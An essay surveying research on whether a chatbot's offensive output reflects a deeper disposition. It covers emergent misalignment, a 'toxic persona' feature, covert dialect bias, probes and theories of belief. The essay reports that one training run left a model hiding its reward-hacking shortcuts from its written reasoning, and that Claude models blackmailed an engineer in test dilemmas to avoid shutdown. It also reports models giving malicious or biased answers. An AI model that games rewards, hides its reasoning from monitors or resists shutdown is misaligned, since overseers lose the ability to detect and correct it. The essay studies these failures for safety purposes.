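A widely shared screenshot can still show more than that the model produced the output once, if the user did nothing unusual and someone reruns the conversation to measure how often the output recurs. But a thousand screenshots may add little to the first if all the users copied the same provocative message, because they sampled one context a thousand times. The calculation above assumes independent conversations drawn from the same range, and conversations with people trying to make a chatbot misbehave don't meet that assumption.

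If two chatbots differ in how readily they produce slurs on request, a requested slur is evidence of which one produced it. If A would translate a hateful letter nine times in ten and B once in ten, a translation favours A as the source by 9 to 1. But this is evidence of how readily a chatbot follows instructions, which is a virtue in a translator. It has no bearing on how the chatbot treats people who don't ask for offensive text.

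Nobody has measured how much more likely bigots with coprolalia are to shout a slur than other people with the condition. Developers can make the equivalent comparison between two models by running both on the same conversations as often as they like. But this only measures how often each model produces slurs, and most people who are alarmed by a slur suspect something worse than a tendency to produce more of them.

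### When an insult belongs to a wider trait

If a colleague uses a slur and means it, people expect him to be unfair in other ways too. The best evidence that language models can work like this comes from experiments in which training a model to have a narrow fault also produced a broad one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and trained it further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. This added training included nothing about people or politics. When they then asked the model a set of unrelated questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious, such as a list of leading Nazis for a user who asked for dinner guests from history. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions.

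In a comparison run, the researchers kept the insecure code but had users request it for a computer security class. The broad change did not appear, just as Claude did not turn malicious when its trainers had explicitly asked it to cheat.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked 44 test questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

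Others have repeated the result on different models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied widely between test questions. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training, so some of the weak points were already there.

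Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o by examining its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to each token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, in this case 2.1 million, only a few of which are active at any moment. They picked the 1,000 features that had increased most after the bad training and tested each by steering, which means adding a feature to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

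Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded most to toxic speech by disreputable characters in ordinary web text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine had to do with sarcasm. Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is close to the persona account of Marks and colleagues, is that rewarding one kind of bad behaviour strengthens the villains among the characters a model has learned, so the model also takes on the villains' other behaviour.

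Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features of this kind in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. To trace the features to their likely sources, they searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with them, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

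In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait, such as evil, and under instructions to show its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of replies (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The researchers then trained two small open models on various flawed datasets and compared how far each trained model's activations had shifted along this vector with how strongly it showed the trait. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across evil, flattery and the invention of facts.

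An insult can therefore be a symptom of something that also affects a model's medical advice. The toxic persona feature makes this especially plausible, because it responds most to toxic speech and causes harmful conduct when researchers turn it up. Somebody who finds a model insulting users for no reason has good grounds to check its other behavior.

Treating each insult as proof of a malicious character would be wrong. In all these experiments, researchers first trained or steered a model to be bad and then observed the effects. None started with a stray insult from an ordinary model and showed that the model was also dangerous, so they don't establish how much more likely a malicious model is to produce such an insult than a harmless one.

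The same feature can also be temporarily active in a model without the trait. Wang and colleagues found that it responds strongly to jailbreaks (messages designed to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character. An insult in such a conversation may show only that one instance is playing a villain. In the badly trained models, the feature was more active on ordinary questions. The difference was so consistent that the researchers could tell the good models they examined from the bad ones by the change in this feature on a single question.

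The wider trait can also vary from case to case. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors. A company that finds its chatbot using slurs would need to test several kinds of conduct to learn how far the problem extends, because it could infer little about the others from a clean result on one.

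### Polite words and biased conduct

A model can also treat a group badly without using an offensive word. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. Many of the texts came in pairs that had the same meaning and differed only in dialect.

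The models associated the African American texts with words such as "rude" and "aggressive". These associations were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in surveys of American students going back to 1933. Yet when the researchers asked openly about Black people, the newer models responded with mostly favourable adjectives. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1%. When the crime was murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

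Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people who sincerely deny being prejudiced. They gave a model two names, each typical of a different social group, and had it put one of them next to each word in a list. They also had it make decisions about two people, such as which should lead a team. They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes concerning race, gender, religion and health. Models that rejected the stereotypes when asked about them directly still tended to follow them in these tasks. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs.

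A fair objection to both studies is that they force the model to choose. No court would convict someone because of a tweet, and a sensible assistant would refuse to pick a team leader by name. A slight association can determine the choice when the model has no other information, but in a real job application the candidate's experience might outweigh it. The tests show that the tendency exists over a contrived range of contexts. It could be much smaller in actual hiring, though a difference of a few percentage points would affect many people if thousands of employers used the same model.

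The models in these studies are also old, and the figures may not apply to their successors. But Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap between words and conduct in their 25 models, for traits unrelated to race. Models often endorsed thinking before acting, then recommended the impulsive option to users who wanted advice. Across the traits, a model's reported values were a poor predictor of its recommendations.

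A model's politeness is weak evidence about whether it discriminates, because developers train nearly all chatbots not to use slurs. If a chatbot that judges people by their dialect and one that does not are both polite in 999,999 conversations out of a million, a polite conversation is equally probable from either. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and only the chatbots' decisions about people can show which is which. A company therefore does not answer a complaint of discrimination by showing that its model rarely uses offensive language.

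### Training away the words

After an incident, a company usually trains the model to stop producing the offensive words, and they usually become rarer. This is worth doing because a slur hurts people whether or not it reflects a disposition in the model. But if the slur was a symptom of an underlying disposition, the training may have removed only its most visible symptom.

Hofmann and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2024. They compared models from before and after training on human feedback, in which people rate replies and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones. The training made what the models wrote about Black people more favourable but had no clear effect on how they judged speakers of African American English. Raters notice an insult at once, but a slightly worse job recommendation looks normal unless they see what the model would have recommended to somebody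 else.

Google produced a more recent example by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means getting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. The penalty was mistakenly extended to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answers. Google had reason to avoid this because its staff read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

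These percentages measure different things, but an example can combine them. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs reflects an equal rise in shortcuts. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and left out 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. Anyone tracking only the model's words would have seen an improvement, because mentions fell, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts more than quadrupled.

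Google's run was small, was not part of any released model, and involved mentions of task shortcuts rather than slurs. But in a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably removed such mentions in the first run.

Companies that penalise slurs normally do so in the final answer, but the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* suggests that this can also change the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The experimenters trained a small model on puzzles and reduced its reward each time a particular word appeared in its output. A model writes its answer as a continuation of its reasoning, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless answer more likely. Training can then favour such reasoning even though nobody set out to reward it. If so, a company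 that penalises slurs in answers could also lose some of the evidence of how they come about.

Training can change a model's conduct as well as its words, and still change it only in the situations the training covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

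Training on close copies of a test improved the score on that test without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues regard this kind of training as risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Similarly, a chatbot that has learned not to use one slur in reply to a list of known provocations could pass its tests and still produce offensive language in other situations.

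Training on material that did not resemble the test worked better. In one dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. Training on this dataset matched the best result from the copied dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. Almost all the benefit came from the quality of the advice. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% when Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and 19% when that step was left out.

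Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in one of the test stories, and Sonnet 4 behaved noticeably worse when the AI was not called Claude. They think that where safety training has left a gap, a model falls back on what it learned earlier, including science fiction about treacherous machines. On this view, much of the training had improved the character called Claude without changing the other characters the network could play. Slurs probably follow the same pattern to some extent, so a tester should count them when the model speaks as another character, unless the role calls for a bigot.

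OpenAI's experiments also suggest that retraining can mostly stop a fault from spreading to other subjects without fully removing the fault. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become broadly malicious through training on insecure code and briefly retrained it on correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, only 0.5% of its answers were malicious. Secure code worked just as well, and needed only about 120 examples. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

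However, targeted training can change a model's behavior beyond the tests used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of a model, including deception and flattery. The agents tuned their methods on public tests. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, and they worked on larger models. This is good evidence against the view that training can only hide a problem. The methods may have generalized because the agents had to improve results on several tests at once, and a trick that works on one test is less likely to work on all of them.

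Lindsey (2026), who leads research at Anthropic on what happens inside its models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also expects a model's outputs and written reasoning to become less informative, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. His team is therefore working on methods that inspect activations directly.

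Such methods can sometimes detect a tendency before it appears in any output. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code or bad health advice into otherwise correct training data. When only 5% of the data was bad, the models scored 0% for misalignment on all 44 questions, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active. Misaligned answers began to appear with more bad data. A developer training a chatbot to stop using slurs could check for the same feature and repeat the dialect test before and after training. If the slurs are gone but the feature is just as active, or the chatbot still recommends worse jobs to people who write in African American English, the training has changed the chatbot's vocabulary more than its tendencies.

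## When a model can be said to believe what it says

Whether a chatbot thinks badly of the people it insults depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed. Even a complete count of the chatbot's slurs and biased decisions could therefore leave the question open. A company that says its model has no opinions and a critic who says that a slur revealed one may agree on all the facts about the model but hold different theories of belief.

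### Whether there are any opinions to disown

On the most sceptical view, a language model has no opinions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless and acquire meaning only in a game of make-believe. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a milder view they call bibliotechnism, which treats a model as something like a photocopier or a printing press that passes on what people have written. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human-written text. On this view a chatbot's slur means what it usually means, but any contempt in it belonged to the people who wrote the training text.

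Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism up to a point, then raise the problem that models can use new names for things. In one case, a model uses "Marion Starlight" as a name for the French revolutionary Robespierre. It can't have inherited that use from earlier writers if none of them used the name that way. Lederman and Mahowald think the easiest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Supposing that it has this intention also lets us predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight.

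Sceptics also appeal to how models work. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, who said in 2022 that a bare-bones model has no real knowledge because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A model may likewise keep track of which sentences are true because that helps it predict text. This reply defeats the sceptic's inference, but Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that it leaves open whether models really do this.

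Interpretationists hold, according to the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by Goldstein and Levinstein, identifies a system's desires with the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs with whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote them. If a chatbot tells one user to hurry to the shop and another to wait until tomorrow, and both recommendations would be helpful if the shop closed at six, then it probably believes that the shop closes at six.

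An isolated slur proves very little to an interpretationist. Goldstein and Lederman suggest that one can predict a chatbot's behavior fairly well by supposing that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals its prompt gives it. An unrequested insult doesn't fit this description. But if such an insult occurs once in a million conversations, the description still predicts the chatbot's behavior better than the supposition that it despises people. The interpreter should therefore treat the insult as a slip, and attribute contempt only if there is a pattern of such conduct.

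One objection to attributing beliefs to models is that a believer must be able to change its mind when it meets strong evidence, but a model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it talks to users. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn from the conversation, in ways that resemble ideal statistical reasoning. They add that the objection might rule out only standing beliefs, not occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. That would matter here because people who call someone a bigot normally mean that he has a standing attitude.

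Cappelen and Dever (2025) give the boldest answer in *Going Whole Hog*, concluding that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from observations of what ChatGPT does and reason from one mental capacity to the others that go with it. A company that accepted this argument could not say that its model has no beliefs for a slur to express. To disown the slur, it would have to show that the model's beliefs are not derogatory.

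Herrmann and Levinstein want evidence of belief from inside the model. We can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose which one will win them a dollar if it happens, but a model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read every number that a model computes. They train a probe, a small separate program, to tell from those numbers alone whether the model is processing a true sentence or a false one. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, each a matter of degree, for calling the signal a probe finds belief-like. The signal should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know, coherent across logically related sentences and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in choosing its output.

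In their example, which is close to the subject of slurs, a model that interviews job candidates might reject someone because of race and offer a respectable reason that had no influence on the decision. An observer who had only the model's words could not tell that they misrepresented its real reason.

Shanahan's position is more moderate than the line about sequence prediction suggests. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) he writes that a simple chatbot cannot check its words against the world and correct them, which he regards as central to belief in the fullest sense. One can still describe it as playing the role of someone with beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he says he meant to urge caution, not to deny on principle that models have beliefs. A simple chatbot asked whether a pot is full of water cannot go and look, but the need for caution lessens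 as developers add abilities such as a camera or a robot's arm. Many chatbots can now search the web and run code. Grok 4, for example, could look up its own surname, although what it found was a joke about Hitler. By this standard, such chatbots are better candidates for belief than the ones Shanahan first wrote about.

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that chatbots have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything, so the term lets us postpone the dispute about real belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these conversations and largely avoids the interesting questions, including those about experience. But for many purposes the mechanics are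 enough. If a bank's chatbot quasi-believes that people from a certain country are dishonest, loan applicants from that country will suffer whether or not the chatbot really believes it. Whether the belief is real matters more to someone who wants to know if the chatbot despises her.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

If beliefs are whatever predicts behaviour, one can test for them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models with three kinds of question. The models judged whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each kind had 500 cases, and each model gave 16 responses to every case.

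| What the model had to do | Responses per case | Example for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| State a probability | 1 | Give the chance of kidney disease as a number |
| Choose one of five levels | 2 | Choose between "very unlikely" and "very likely" |
| Make a plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Apply a threshold | 4 | Screen if the chance is at least 10% |
| Weigh two errors | 4 | Screen if missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless test |
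| Accept or decline a bet | 4 | Win nine points if the patient is ill, lose one if not |

A model that believes something about the patient should give responses that hang together. Smolin and Wilder therefore assigned a single number, z, to each case. It lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, or that the player is a werewolf. For each yes-or-no response j, they assumed that:

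logit P(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model answers yes, for example by recommending the screening. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which turns probabilities into numbers of any size. The constant αⱼ measures how readily the model answers yes to request j in general, and βⱼ measures how strongly its answer depends on z. Both are the same for every patient, so only z can explain why the model recommends screening one patient and not another. The model's stated probability also depends on z and should equal it on average.

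Suppose that α and β are both 2 for the screening decision. A model will then recommend screening about 8% of the time when its z is 10%, half the time when z is about 27%, and about 88% of the time when z is 50%. If α and β are both 10, the model still recommends screening half the time at 27%, but almost never at 10% and almost always at 50%. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to this second pattern, acting as if they had a cut-off.

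The equation is deliberately rigid because, with a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any set of responses, however confused, and the test would prove nothing.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on some of the cases. On other cases, they calculated z from the model's probability judgements alone and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranks in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three areas, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Less capable models did much worse. For the most capable models, predictions in one area remained accurate even when the constants came from the other two. Adding a second number for each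 case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

Weak models also responded differently to equivalent requests. A threshold of one in three, a missed case that counts twice as much as a needless test, and a bet that wins two points or loses one should all lead to the same choice. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher z. The strongest models largely avoided this inconsistency.

For an interpretationist, these results are direct evidence that capable models have beliefs about patients and werewolves. Smolin and Wilder are more reserved, and note that a sceptic could accept all of the results and still deny that the models believe anything. The sceptic could point to a simple risk calculator that turns a patient's age and blood pressure into a probability and derives every decision from it. It would pass the test perfectly, but hardly anyone thinks such a calculator has beliefs.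 An interpretationist can answer that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to the calculator, because its formula is short enough to predict its decisions directly, while nobody can predict a large language model that way. Herrmann and Levinstein would presumably want to find something corresponding to z inside the model before attributing beliefs to it.

The test also covers only factual yes-or-no questions. A model's view of a patient's kidneys is no evidence of its view of the patient's ethnic group. The results make it harder for a company to maintain that its most capable model has no beliefs, but they give no reason to think that the model has derogatory beliefs.

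For the best models, the single stated probability captured over 90% of what all the other responses revealed about z, so asking the model was nearly as good as testing it at length. This may not hold for derogatory beliefs. Developers have far more reason to train a model to speak well of ethnic groups than to be tactful about kidney disease, so its stated opinion of an ethnic group could be a much poorer guide to what it believes.

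### Whose belief it would be

If a chatbot holds a belief, the holder could be its weights, the instance running in one conversation, or the persona it speaks as.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* why it is hard to identify what holds a language model's beliefs. The same weights behave so differently in different conversations that no consistent set of beliefs predicts all of their behaviour. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since a data centre in New York may produce one reply and another in Texas the next, while each chip serves many users at once. Chalmers concludes that we talk to a thread, which is tied to the memory of one conversation and can continue even if the company switches models partway through.

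Beckmann and Butlin think that when a different model takes over a conversation, the user is talking to a different mind. When a Claude model was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the new line, and steered towards that ending. If another model took over after the first two words of that line, it would receive the text but not the plan, and might well finish with "habit". They therefore identify the mind with the instance rather than the thread, which can continue across models. If they are right and a company quietly passes an insulted user to a different model, the apology comes from something that didn't produce the insult.

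To measure how much instances of one model differ, Smolin and Wilder had two mid-level models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each area. For each case they generated five separate pieces of reasoning, then five separate probability estimates from each. About half of the variation among a model's estimates for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. An instance thus tends to stay near the conclusion it has reasoned its way to, while another instance with the same weights settles on a different one. Responses from one instance still helped to predict those of another, so the weights account for part of the belief. If the same is true of attitudes to people, a slur that follows a long and peculiar chain of reasoning is evidence mainly about the instance that produced it.

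Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs to the character, not to the network. They illustrate the difference with a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or the author may be mistaken. A chatbot's false statement can arise in either way. A slur nearly always resembles the first case, because any current model can explain why the word is vile and can still produce it for a character who enjoys using it.

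But the persona can affect a model's internal signals as well as its words. Beckmann and Butlin describe work in which a signal for whether a claim is true changed with the persona. Another signal tracked how much a model liked a task. In the default assistant, it was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it was strong for phishing. Other researchers found that a model's signals for truth stayed largely intact when it convincingly impersonated historical figures, but changed more when training on insecure code made it broadly misaligned.

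Beckmann and Butlin infer that some roles are shallow and that others amount to a change of character. An assistant that is only playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed much more deeply into the role does not. So when a chatbot uses a slur in a sketch that a user requested, one can test whether it is only playing a role by checking whether it also begins to treat falsehoods about the group as true and to help with things it would normally refuse.

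In a small experiment on how a persona lasts, researchers took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but moved the stored activations from the model's earlier replies back towards those of an ordinary assistant. When asked "who are you?", the unaltered model called itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten, while the altered one called itself a language model every time. A chatbot that turns abusive may stay abusive partly because of the stored activations from its earlier replies, although the experiment covered only one model and one conversation.

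If the persona holds the belief, a chatbot that drifts from helpful assistant to bigot and back has contained two minds in turn, and the assistant could truthfully say that the slur was someone else's. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously but acknowledge an objection to it. People usually regard Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head, as the same man before and after the accident. A new persona also keeps access to everything the old one had represented in the conversation, as Gage kept his memories.

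Some evidence also suggests that a model can have preferences outside the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether its task will be a probability problem (heads) or planning to poison a city's water supply (tails). The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the model generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model, which had not been post-trained, usually rated both results about equally likely. So post-training had affected what the network wrote even when it was not speaking as the Assistant.

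Some beliefs may change with the persona more than others. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two questionnaires designed for people and assigned them different identities in one-sentence instructions. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or a tax accountant hardly changed whether it described the world as good or safe. But telling it that it was an accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed many answers to the second, broader survey, especially on moral and social questions. Opinions about groups of people seem more likely to resemble these moral and social answers than the general outlook on the world, so a tester should expect them to change with the role.

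Whether to treat the persona, the instance or the model as the holder of a belief depends on the purpose. A user who wants to know how a chatbot will treat her tomorrow should consider the default persona, because that is what she will encounter in a new instance. An engineer who wants to explain yesterday's insult has to examine the instance that produced it. A critic who calls the model itself a bigot needs evidence from many instances and several personas.

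### What a slur could show a model to believe

A slur on its own is neither true nor false, so someone who takes it as evidence of belief must say which belief. The model may believe that the reader belongs to a certain group, that the word offends, or that an insult usually comes next in such a conversation. None of these beliefs is derogatory. A lexicographer knows how offensive a word is, and a model might infer a reader's background from a surname alone.

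The critic's alarm would be justified if the model believed that members of the group have some bad quality or deserve worse treatment than other people. Contempt goes further, because it includes a readiness to slight people and discount their interests. A person can accept an unflattering generalisation with regret and still treat everyone decently. An interpretationist would look for contempt in what the model does when a member of the group and someone else want the same thing.

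Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is also hard to apply to a belief that someone is contemptible. Researchers can check a truth probe on sentences such as "Paris is in France", but they have no answer key for which people are contemptible. They would have to calibrate the probe on something else, such as passages in which a writer plainly expresses contempt or respect.

### A test for contempt

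Smolin and Wilder's method suggests how one might look for contempt in behaviour. The cases would now be groups of people, perhaps sixty of them, including invented nationalities and occupations such as dentistry so that no model could recognise every item as a test of prejudice. In place of the degree of belief, each group g would have a number z(g) for how negative the model's attitude to it is. The number could be positive or negative, so the equation no longer needs a logit on the right:

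logit P(aⱼ = 1 | g) = αⱼ + βⱼ × z(g), with βⱼ > 0

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model gave an unfavourable response of type j. Some responses would be words, such as the adjectives a model supplies for a character in a story. Others would be judgements, such as who was to blame for an ambiguous quarrel or whether a witness was honest. The rest would be decisions about a tenancy, a loan or a suspension from an online forum. Each item would have versions that differed only in the person's group.

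Each item would also have to give enough facts about the individual to make the group irrelevant. Otherwise, a model might refuse loans to more members of one group only because that group is poorer on average, which would be unfair and possibly illegal but wouldn't be contempt. The tester should never ask for a slur, but should count any that appear.

The tester would estimate the constants using forty of the groups. For the other twenty, they would work out z from the judgements alone and use it to try to predict the words and decisions. Accurate predictions would be good evidence, by an interpretationist's standard, that the model has a single attitude towards each group, and the sign and size of z would show which groups it looks down on.

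If the model's decisions fit together but its words do not fit with them, one number would not be enough to describe it. This is likely, because models often speak well of a group and then judge its members more harshly. An interpretationist might then say that the model has a low opinion of the group and a policy of not expressing it. The model may instead have only scattered associations, such as one between a dialect and laziness that never affects its view of anyone's honesty. People would still have reason to complain about each association, but "the model despises the group" would be a poor summary.

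Comparing a model's unrequested slurs with how it otherwise treats the same groups could show whether the slurs express an attitude at all. If they fall mainly on groups that the model also treats badly in other ways, they match the rest of its conduct, as a sincere bigot's slurs do. If they fall just as often on groups that it otherwise treats well, something else is producing them, perhaps the frequency of abuse in the training text. Because slurs are so rare, a tester might need millions of conversations to tell.

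An investigator could examine a particular incident by cutting the conversation off just before the slur and asking the model for the judgements and decisions in many separate runs. If the slur were left in, the model might answer like someone who had just said it, which would spoil the result. Comparing these runs with others that start from a blank conversation would show whether the attitude was confined to that instance.

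Behaviour alone would not reveal whether a model's polite answers conceal something. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, looked for similar concealment in a different setting. They gave the model Gemma 4 12B a story about a doctor who discovers a colleague billing an insurer for services he never provided. In most versions, the doctor reports the colleague. The model rated how much duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague motivated the doctor. Like other models, it gave the doctor more credit and suspected less malice than human readers did.

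Wu and Shi tested whether the model represented the malice without reporting it. They trained a probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated reason for what someone did. They then read the probes just before the model gave its rating and put the readings on a single scale, where 1 corresponds to the probe's training texts that state the motive and 0 to those that state its opposite.

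When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the model's internal reading for a wish to harm was 0.10 and its rating was −0.02, a gap well within the margin of error. The reading and rating for self-interest also agreed. But the model exaggerated the doctor's good motives rather than hiding malice, rating duty at 1.18 against an internal reading of 0.69, and concern for others at 0.79 against 0.05. The probe would probably have detected malice if there had been any, because its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story said outright that the doctor wanted to do harm. Wu and Shi also raised the model's ratings of selfish and malicious motives to human levels by shifting its activations, which suggests that the signals they found affect its answers.

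Researchers could do the same for attitudes to groups, using passages of contempt and respect to train the probes. If a model rated a group warmly while the probe showed contempt, that would support the critic's suspicion. If the probe showed indifference, the warmth would be a kind of flattery, a much smaller fault than hidden contempt. Wu and Shi's results make flattery look only slightly more likely, because they concern one fictional whistleblower and one fairly small model. Developers probably also put much more effort into stopping models from disparaging ethnic groups than into making them think well of whistleblowers, so there may be more to conceal in models' attitudes to ethnic groups.

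A probe of this kind could easily mislead, because it might respond whenever contempt is the subject. A model translating a hateful letter, for example, must represent the writer's contempt to translate it well. Researchers would need to test the probe on neutral material, such as an ordinary tenancy application from a member of the group. They would also need to weaken the signal it detects and see whether the model's decisions about such applicants changed. If the decisions stayed the same, the probe would have found the model's representation of contempt rather than an attitude of its own.

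## Whether a model can tell the words it meant from the words it did not

If a chatbot insults someone and is then asked whether it meant to, it will probably say no and apologise. People give some weight to that answer from a person, because a person usually knows what he was trying to say. An adult with coprolalia can often even report the urge that came before the word. A chatbot's answer is another output, and it is evidence about the insult only if it depends in some way on what produced the insult.

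### Disowning an inserted word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first published 2025) looked for such a dependence in Anthropic's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence and asked it to say the word that came to mind. He then filled in the model's reply himself with a random word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident.

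A model could arrive at that answer by rereading the conversation and inferring that "bread" was out of place, as anyone with the transcript could. Or it could draw on what it had computed before the word appeared, when it was preparing a different response. Its answer resembles a speaker's knowledge of his own intention only if the model draws on those earlier computations.

To find out, Lindsey changed the model's earlier computations but not the text. He derived a pattern of activations for the concept of bread, much as researchers derive persona vectors, and added it to the model's activations at the sentence before the prefilled word. The model then accepted "bread" more often as the word it had meant to say. If it had relied only on the text, the added pattern should have made no difference.

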